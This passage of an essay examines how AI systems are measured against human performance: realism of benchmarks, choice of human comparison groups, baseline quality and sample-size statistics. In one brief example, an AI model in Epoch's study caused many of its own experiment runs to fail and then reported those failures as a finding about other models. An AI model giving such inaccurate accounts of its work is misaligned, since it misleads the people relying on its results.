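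Scores on the public tasks have risen a great deal since then. Mercor, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, lists five 2026 models that score between 78.6% and 86.0%. The same models score between 57.8% and 65.3% on an extended set of tasks that Mercor wrote and kept private. Four of the five drop by 23 to 27 points. The fifth, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, drops by only 13 points and moves from last place on the public tasks to first on the private ones. If the private tasks were simply harder, all five models should have dropped by similar amounts. The uneven drops suggest that some models had benefited from training on the public tasks or very similar ones.

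In another current version of GDPval, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rates models only against one another, not against humans, using Elo scores as in chess. On the usual scale, a gap of 45 points, roughly how far GPT-6 Astra trails the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, means that the higher-rated model should win about 56% of comparisons. This is useful for choosing between models, but both could be far above or far below a human professional.

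### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead bought work that freelancers had already finished. Most of it came from people on Upwork, a freelancing website, who received an average of $41 for each old project. The final set has 240 projects, including animated videos, architectural drawings, product designs, web games and data analysis. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut.

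The projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, taking professionals 28.9 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5. Mazeika and colleagues found that the completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, which is a modest step towards what Brunswik wanted. The types of work match less well, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The team excluded tutoring and project management because they require dealing with clients or colleagues. They also excluded search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser.

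Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a majority decides that a client would accept the AI's work and that it is at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did better at audio editing, logos, written reports and charts for the web.

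The scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, later listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of about one project. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes the figure from Anthropic's published comparisons. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so the earlier figure is badly out of date as evidence of what AI can't do.

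Better testing conditions account for some of the increase. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out, and found that this improved the results. Freelancers have similar advantages, so this seems a fair way to test, but the scores measure the model and its setup together.

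### Why realistic suites disagree

Two of the models appear on both Mercor's leaderboard and the Remote Labor Index:

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |

All three task sets consist of realistic professional work, but a reader who saw only one column would get a very different impression from one who saw only another. The percentages are not directly comparable, because they use different scales and come from different test set-ups.

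The choice of projects is part of the explanation. GDPval samples salaried office occupations, where the product is often a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while the Remote Labor Index samples freelance commissions, with much more design, video, audio and 3D work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing and web search. This description is a little unfair, since some GDPval tasks involve video or engineering drawings, but the mix of work is clearly different. The two sets sample different markets, so neither is the only realistic one.

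Even the effect of task length depends on which projects are tested. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and get steadily worse as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast that measures AI progress by how long a person would need for the tasks a system can complete may therefore work for programming but fail for freelance work in general.

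How much context a task supplies also affects how closely it resembles real work. GDPval's requests and the Remote Labor Index's briefs both contain enough information to do the job. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one model that ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. An assignment that supplied the settings would not have exposed this mistake.

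The grading rule also matters. The best models in Epoch's test met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every product or sent it back for revision. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows a similar gap on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a suite of 122 professional tasks, with a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%.

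Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a system has a 97% chance of meeting each one. If failures are independent, the chance that it meets all 20 is 0.97^20, or about 54%. A tester would therefore report a score of about 97% when counting requirements met, but only about 54% when counting finished jobs. The lower figure is more useful to a client who needs the whole job done.

Whether a product beats a professional's is a slightly different question from whether it is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost to a human one, and the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work could cause serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. So a system can lose most of its comparisons and still produce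 plenty of usable work, or win most of them and occasionally make a mistake that no employer would tolerate.

### What happens when people judge the code

Programming allows a cleaner test of the grading rule, because testers can grade the same code both automatically and by hand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. When METR reviewed the passing code by the standards a maintainer would apply, none of it was ready to use. The code mostly did what the task required but had problems such as missing tests, thin documentation and poor formatting.

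The model is old now, and current models would do much better on those 18 tasks. The gap between the two ways of judging is the more lasting result. An automatic test checks whether code works, while a maintainer also has to consider whether people will be able to understand and change it later.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also rated software tasks for "messiness", using 16 properties that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as an environment that changes during the task or a mistake that the worker cannot undo. Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. On this evidence, a tidy benchmark exaggerates what a system can do now but may still give a fair idea of how fast systems are improving.

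### The trade-off between realism and control

Despite these results, short, artificial tests are still used, partly because realistic tasks take so long to grade. For its main results, GDPval needed nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour. Across 220 tasks, that is roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The Remote Labor Index is much faster to grade, with evaluators spending an average of 11 minutes on each product. But 11 minutes is not long to inspect something that took a professional days, and Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the AI work gets better and its faults become harder to see.

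Using an AI system as the judge would save most of this money. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but made the newest ones look two to three times as capable as they were. One bathroom design project shows how this can happen. The client had asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, and current agents are weak at that kind of computer use. Researchers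 who rely on such a judge to compare models with humans could conclude that the models match professionals well before they do.

Expert graders sometimes disagree too. On GDPval, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. On open-ended tasks, some disagreement will remain however much a tester spends.

Realistic tasks also mix abilities. If an agent produces a bad engagement ring, it may have misread the photograph, failed to operate the design software or neglected to check its work. A narrow test can vary one thing while holding everything else constant.

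Random sampling from real life also tends to miss rare events, as Nastase and colleagues acknowledge in the case of brain research. In a random week, a bookkeeper probably won't discover a fraud and a pilot probably won't face an engine fire. Yet people judge both partly by how they would handle such events. A suite that is faithful to ordinary work therefore also needs some deliberately chosen emergencies.

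Success on narrow tests may not carry over to real life. Nastase and colleagues give the example of a face recognition network, which can match people at the task if it learns from ordinary photographs that vary in lighting, angle and expression, but would fail badly if it had learned only from a tightly controlled set of pictures. Results on tidy problems can likewise be a poor guide to work in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, yet it completed only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

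*Pathways to AGI* attributes this to a difference between "closed worlds" and open ones. Exam questions and coding problems come with fixed rules and complete instructions. People often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has explained the rules. This description seems right, but it doesn't show that every narrow test is useless. Some narrow tests may predict open-ended ability very well, and measuring the correlation would show whether they do.

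Burnell and colleagues recommend using both cognitive tests and trials on complete pieces of work. They expect the trials to help people decide whether to deploy a system and predict its economic effects, and they say cognitive tests cannot replace these trials.

This is persuasive as advice to developers, but anyone deciding whether a system is an AGI also needs to know what to do when the two kinds of test disagree. If a system matches people on every narrow test and still can't complete ordinary commissions, the commissions are better evidence, because a definition that compares systems with people at tasks is about the tasks themselves. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failed projects to missing abilities, such as checking one's own work in images and sound, but they did so after the projects had failed. The studies that Burnell and colleagues have asked for, linking narrow scores to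 practical work, would be more convincing if they predicted which projects a system will fail.

### Signs of a suite with poor ecological validity

A reader can spot many weak suites without any technical knowledge. These are warning signs:

- The description promises "real-world tasks" but doesn't specify whose work they come from or how the builders picked them.
- The builders kept only tasks that a computer can mark, or left out whole kinds of work without publishing the exclusions.
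- The instructions do part of the job, for instance by pointing to the right file and the right method.
- The headline score gives partial credit, although a user would need the finished product.
- Scores drop sharply when somebody writes new tasks of the same kind.
- The builders remove tasks once AI can do them. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. This makes sense for tracking what remains, but it means that the average understates how much of the original work AI can do.
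- The system has help that ordinary users lack. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" but thought that it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.
- The people in the comparison lack their usual tools. Morris and colleagues point out that a fair test of a self-driving car's safety may need to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is what the car would replace.

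## Choosing the people to compare with

Even with realistic tasks and fair grading, a score is "human-level" only in comparison with particular people. The main frameworks use three different reference groups, and a system can look expert compared with one group and mediocre compared with another.

### The groups in use

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, which suits specialised work. Hardly anyone can interpret an X-ray, so a system that does it better than the average adult may still be useless, and a hospital will want to know how it compares with radiologists. But someone has to decide who counts as skilled. The median bookkeeper is much easier to beat if the group includes everyone who once took a course than if it includes only people who keep books for a living.

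Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one imagined person, the "well-educated adult". This focuses the comparison on abilities that educated people often have, so a system doesn't need the combined expertise of every profession. It also takes less work, because they set many of the pass marks themselves instead of testing people. For example, a system needs more than 85% on PIQA, a benchmark of physical common sense.

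Some of these marks are much higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. In the sciences, proficiency means scoring a 5, the top grade, in Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a 5 often means the 80th percentile or better among test-takers, most of whom have recently studied the subject. Full marks for general knowledge require this standard in two of three sciences, two of five social sciences and two of four kinds of history. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person, not just someone with a degree, and many good lawyers and engineers would not reach it.

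Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability, and they require the education because everyday situations draw on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. This group is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, since anyone can recruit a similar sample and repeat the test. However, the proposal doesn't specify a country, and the median would probably differ between Norway and the whole world.

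### One system, two percentiles

Suppose that 10% of adults can program, and that a system programs better than all the adults who can't and 30% of those who can. The system is at the 93rd percentile of adults (90% plus 30% of the remaining 10%) but only the 30th percentile of programmers. The Levels of AGI scale compares systems with skilled adults, so this system doesn't even reach "Competent", which requires the 50th percentile. If the scale used all adults, the system would rate as "Expert".

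For any system that beats everyone without the skill:

*percentile among all adults = share without the skill + (share with the skill × percentile among the skilled)*

The rarer the skill, the more the choice of group matters:

| Share of adults with the skill | Percentile among the skilled | Percentile among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 65 |
| 10% | 30 | 93 |
| 1% | 30 | 99.3 |

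If only 1% of adults have a skill, a system can be worse than all of those who have it and still reach the 99th percentile of adults. A representative sample is therefore a poor comparison group for professional skills. This matters less for most of what Burnell and colleagues want to test, because everyone has some attention and some memory. But they also count legal, medical and coding knowledge as part of memory, and most of their sample would have little of that knowledge.

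GPT-4's percentile on the American bar exam depends on which people it is compared with. In 2023 OpenAI put its score in about the top 10% of test-takers. That roughly fits the February sitting, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. The same score is at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and slightly below the median among those who pass.

### A standard that few people would meet

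Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores above the human median in all ten of their faculties, and expect it to do well in many real-world settings. Most people would not meet this standard, because they are above the median at some things and below it at others. A person has a one-in-two chance of being above the median in any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were independent, the chance of being above it in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

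People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so human abilities are not independent. Suppose instead that scores follow the normal curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. In a simple model of this, each person gets eleven independent random numbers from the same normal curve, one for each of the ten faculties and one shared by all of them. The score in each faculty is its own number minus the shared one, which acts as a general handicap. The shared number accounts for half the variation in every score, so any two scores correlate at 0.5. The median score in each faculty is zero.

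A person is then above the median in all ten faculties exactly when the shared number is the lowest of the eleven. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

By the same reasoning, 1 person in 11 is below the median in all ten faculties. A system exactly at every median would beat only those people in every faculty, and everyone else would be better than it in at least one. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above every median can match "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. They also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, a standard that only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach, given the same correlations.

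Comparing with skilled adults sets a standard even further from any real person's abilities. If a suite tests 100 skills and 10% of adults have each one, the average adult has ten of the skills and is in the better half of practitioners for five. A Competent AGI would have to at least match the median skilled adult in most of the 100.

One objection is that a definition most people would fail seems to describe something other than general intelligence, since people are the standard example of it. Such a definition can also mislead the public, who may hear that AI is still below "human level" when it is only below a level that few people reach.

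The usual reply is that the bar is meant to show a machine's uses or effects, not who counts as a person. Failing an exam in contract law doesn't make someone less intelligent or less deserving of rights. But a firm considering handing its contracts to a machine needs to know how the machine compares with lawyers. Similarly, someone worried about AI designing weapons will care more about how it compares with specialists than with the average adult.

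The reply justifies a high bar, but not calling it "human-level". A report could avoid the confusion by naming the comparison group, as in "matches the median practising accountant".

Another option is to compare the system with ordinary adults who have had a fixed amount of training in each task, perhaps a month. This would give people credit for being able to learn, which is a large part of what makes them general. The main problem is the amount of labor required. With 50 trainees for each of 100 tasks, the training alone would take 5,000 person-months, or more than 400 person-years.

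### How testers collect human baselines

Even a well-chosen comparison group is of little use if its performance isn't measured properly. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that the original tests may have been careful, but readers cannot tell.

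To find out how much such details matter, they tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. The main tests gave two possible answers to each question. Average accuracy on them ranged from 66.9% for people who glimpsed the picture before reading the question to 81.0% for people who read the question first and had unlimited time to look. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who only glimpsed the picture, but 6 beat those tested under the best conditions.

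An 80-millisecond glimpse is much harsher than most test conditions, so these figures exaggerate how much ordinary baselines are likely to differ. But even among people who viewed the picture at their own pace, reading the question first raised scores by about 5 points. The number of answer choices had a larger effect. On a subset of 192 questions, people scored 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five options than with only two.

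Screens can also lower human scores. V\*, a benchmark that depends on spotting small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best on a sample of its questions, possibly because some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. A model that beats them may be "superhuman" only because it had a better view of the images. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in, or else stating that the display limited the human score.

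Earlier claims about language had similar problems. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a suite of ten language tasks on which the best systems had outscored people on six. The systems answered every test question, but on most of the tasks people answered only a small sample, in one case 3% of the questions. Where their pay was known, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The lowest rate was for a reading task on which the systems did better, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to the gap. For six of the tasks, the human baseline included only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round.

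Most of the tasks also combined several people's answers by majority vote. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A system that scores 88% does better than each person but worse than the majority vote, so researchers need to report which comparison they are making.

Sample size matters more for percentiles than for averages. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests cognitive abilities in language models, used 36 people in three groups of 12: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. If a system beats 6 of 12 randomly chosen people, its true percentile could plausibly be from about 21 to 79. Narrowing that range to 3 points either side of the median would take roughly a thousand people. Comparing systems near the 99th percentile would take many more, because a thousand people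 would include only about ten at that level.

Some human scores are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with people on several benchmarks. For two of them, a set of office tasks and a set of household chores for robots, it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such things. But people also routinely make mistakes on these tasks, so assuming 100% makes AI look further behind than it is.

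AI has also made recruitment harder. Many researchers find participants through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) warns that AI-generated answers are contaminating data from these platforms. A "human" baseline could then include another model's answers. Skilled people may also refuse to work without AI. When METR (2026) studied how much AI tools speed up programmers, a growing number of developers declined to take part for this reason, and METR thinks a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who joined. The people still willing to provide an unaided baseline may therefore be unusual.

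Better reporting would solve some of this by letting readers give less weight to a poor human baseline, though it wouldn't fix the baseline itself. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) noted that machine learning had no agreed standard for testing people, and proposed one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to disclose how they recruited people, any likely bias in the sample, and differences between the human and AI tests. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why.

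### Whether people may use tools

In a 2025 Microsoft test, an AI system correctly diagnosed 85% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors managed 19.9%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the doctors were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. The result therefore doesn't show how the system compares with doctors at work, who look things up and refer hard cases to specialists.

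Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools that the AI system will have. This is fair, but if both sides can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore switch search off for common-sense questions and leave it on for current affairs.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared with AI should have AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. Recent benchmarks have made different choices. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build AI agents for business users. Two people attempted each task using the AI coding assistant Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and had a soft limit of four hours. The AI system did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead.

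*TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, gives people only part of that help. Its 24 paid experts used the same AI model as the systems to write code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This works well when a test measures one ability, because people get help with everything else. The baseline is still demanding, because it is the best human attempt at each task and at least two experts try each one. The better of two experts drawn at random is, on average, at the 67th percentile of experts.

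If people may use any AI, however, the bar rises with every new model. They could even use the system being tested, submitting its answer when it is good and correcting it when it isn't. The system could then match a sensible user but hardly ever beat one, no matter how capable it became. This is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to keep a person involved. To decide whether a system is an AGI, it makes more sense to let people use only the tools available at a stated date, for instance by giving accountants the software they had in 2020. Otherwise a system that qualified one year could fail the next without having changed.

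### When systems outgrow human tests

The hardest questions on an intelligence test only need to be hard enough to separate the most able people. A system that answers them all gets the top score whether it is slightly better than those people or far better, which is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where a test can't distinguish a poor performer from a much worse one.

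In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of a standard adult IQ test to six models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models mostly scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles, all scored below the 1st percentile except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached the 10th.

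They then built a replacement, the AIQ Benchmark, with much harder questions. The memory tasks in the IQ test stop at eight or nine items, while the new versions go up to 1,600. Scores on the benchmark differed widely between successive models, and reasoning in words improved much faster than the same reasoning in pictures. The vocabulary test was still too easy, with models scoring about as well on rare words as on common ones.

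To measure these differences, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues scaled the new scores against other models instead of people. Such scores help track progress, but they can't establish that a system matches the median adult. A definition of AGI doesn't need them to, at least for a system's strong abilities, because a system that has reached the ceiling of a good human test has already passed any bar set at the human median. How far it exceeds the ceiling matters only for claims about superhuman ability.

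Tasks that nearly everyone can do cause a different problem, because most people get the maximum score. Suppose 95% of adults answer all 20 questions on a common-sense test correctly. A system that gets 19 right scores 95% but is no higher than the 5th percentile. On tests like this, a percentile makes one mistake look like a severe disability. The error rate and the amount of harm the errors would do are more informative.

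## Deciding how many tasks to test

After choosing a universe of tasks and a group of people to compare with, a tester must decide how many tasks to try. Nobody can test everything, but a system that passes four tests may be unable to do anything else. The best-known lists have only four, five or ten items, with little explanation of why.

### Lists of four, five and ten

In 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, a psychologist and a prominent critic of current AI, named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

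- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert
- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check

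Musk would win if AI managed three of the five tasks. Marcus argued that one or two would not show that anyone had "nailed the general part" of AGI. This is a reason to require more than two tasks, but it doesn't explain why three is enough or why the list has five. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. Morris and colleagues approved of attaching a test to a definition, but doubted that passing these five tasks would be sufficient for AGI, even if failing some of them counts against a system.

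At the end of 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dropped the physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances in robot hardware. Their ten tasks fall into three levels:

| Who might be able to do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
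| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the judges can allow some tailoring, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight would be "strong evidence" of generality. They don't explain why they chose eight, although the threshold makes a big difference. Only six tasks are within reach of ordinary adults and experts, so a system must also do at least two of the four that hardly anyone can do, whereas a threshold of six would require none of those four.

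AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the bet's ten tasks, with a passing mark of eight, among the proposed tests of general intelligence, but notes that no test is generally accepted.

The judges need not rule until after 2027, so the only verdicts so far are informal. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *2025 in AI predictions*, however, judged that AI could perhaps already pass the reading task. AI has come much closer to passing the maths task since Marcus wrote. Within days, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to AGI Society, a stronger internal model found the proof and GPT-6 Astra then put it into checkable form. The proof was very hard, but it is only one, and the bet requires success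 on arbitrary proofs.

The evidence on code is harder to interpret. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is about very large software projects whose results are easy to check. A commenter argues that many of these projects consist of small steps, especially when the programmer has a working version to copy and tests to pass. A non-expert who describes a program in plain language supplies neither. Of the tasks on the 2022 list, cooking looks furthest from being achieved, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

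Forecasters expected AI to fail the ten-task test but pass the five-task one. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the ten-task bet. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the original five tasks before 2030. The five-task question's later deadline and the very hard tasks on the longer list explain some of the difference.

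Metaculus, a forecasting site, also has two questions about when general AI will arrive. Each depends on four conditions:

| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
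| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the harder of two lists of conditions for general AI. Around the end of 2025, forecasters expected a system to meet these conditions in October 2033 and the weaker ones in August 2027. The lists are the same length, but the choice of items moves the forecast by about six years.

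Most of the conditions on the weaker list may already be met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game was left. The Turing test result is strong, since judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans, as Johnson reports for the University of California. The SAT result is more doubtful because a model trained on much of the web has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely disclose what their training data contains.

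### What a few passes can establish

Suppose a tester draws ten tasks at random from the universe and a system passes eight. The best single estimate is that the system can do 80% of the universe, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. This range is a 95% confidence interval. If the true share were below 44%, a system would pass eight or more tasks less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 97%, the system would pass eight or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly:

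| Result | 95% interval for the share of the universe |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

A mark of three out of five is easy to reach by luck. A system that can do exactly half of the tasks in the universe has a 50% chance of passing at least three out of five. Its chance of passing at least eight out of ten is only about 5%, but a system that can do 60% of the tasks has a 17% chance.

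A tester can also start from the claim and work out how many tasks are needed to support it. To support "this system can do at least 90% of the universe", the tester needs a run of passes that would be unlikely if the claim were false. A system that can do exactly 90% passes *n* random tasks in a row with probability 0.9^*n*, which is 5.2% for 28 tasks and 4.7% for 29. So 29 passes with no failures support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation is one-sided because the tester only wants a lower limit. Supporting "at least 99%" takes 299 passes with no failures. If the four Metaculus conditions were a random sample, meeting all of them would support only "at least 47%".

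But requiring a perfect run is harsh. A system that can do 95% of the tasks in the universe, above the 90% in the claim, would get through 29 tasks without a failure only 23% of the time. A longer test can be fairer by allowing some failures. With 200 tasks and up to 12 failures allowed, a system at 90% would pass only about 3% of the time, while a system at 95% would pass about 80% of the time.

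All of these figures assume that the tasks are drawn at random from a defined universe, and none of the lists above was made that way. Marcus chose tasks that he expected AI to fail, and a company advertising a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model will pass. A system that can do only 500 of the 1,000 tasks in a universe will still pass 299 in a row if somebody picks them from those 500. An interval calculated from hand-picked tasks doesn't show how the system would do on the rest of the universe, however many tasks are tested.

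A defender of Marcus's approach could treat his tasks as hard cases rather than a sample, but this works only if success at hard tasks guarantees success at easier ones. An engineer can test a bridge with one very heavy lorry because a bridge that holds the lorry will also hold a bicycle. Current AI systems, however, often succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems but failed most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. A few hard tasks would be enough only if one general ability lay behind nearly all the others.

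### Why 1,000 questions may be worth only 33

A benchmark with thousands of questions can still be a small sample of tasks if many of the questions are similar. A system that answers one question about contract law correctly will probably answer the next one correctly too, so the second question adds less information than a question about something else.

Imagine a suite of 1,000 questions, with 100 in each of ten domains, and a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same domain. If a system gets 80% right overall, then after one correct answer it has an 86% chance on another question from that domain. After a wrong answer, its chance is only 56%. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people from each of a few towns, and they correct for it with this formula:

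*effective number = total questions / (1 + (questions per domain − 1) × correlation)*

The denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and 1,000 / 30.7 is about 33, so the suite provides as much information about the wider universe of tasks as 33 independent questions would. For a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, compared with 2.5 points if all 1,000 questions were independent.

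Adding questions to the same domains barely helps. Even with a million in each, the effective number of questions could not rise above 10 / 0.3, which is also about 33. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 100 domains would raise the effective number to 270. GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations. If the correlation within an occupation were also 0.3, the 220 public tasks would be equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the full set of 1,320 to only 136. Six times as many tasks would give about a third more information about occupations in general.

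This penalty applies only when the tested domains stand in for untested ones. Hendrycks and colleagues treat their ten domains as the whole of what counts, so for a suite that covers all ten, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of questions within each domain. With a correlation of 0.3, variation within domains is about 70% of the total, so the 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 / 0.7, or roughly 1,400, independent ones. The same suite can therefore give a precise estimate of performance on the ten domains but a very imprecise estimate of performance on cognitive tasks in general.

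Repeated trials have a similar limit. AI systems often give different answers to the same request, so it makes sense to run each task several times. But a hundred attempts at one tax return give a precise success rate for that return and very little information about others.

### Generalizability theory

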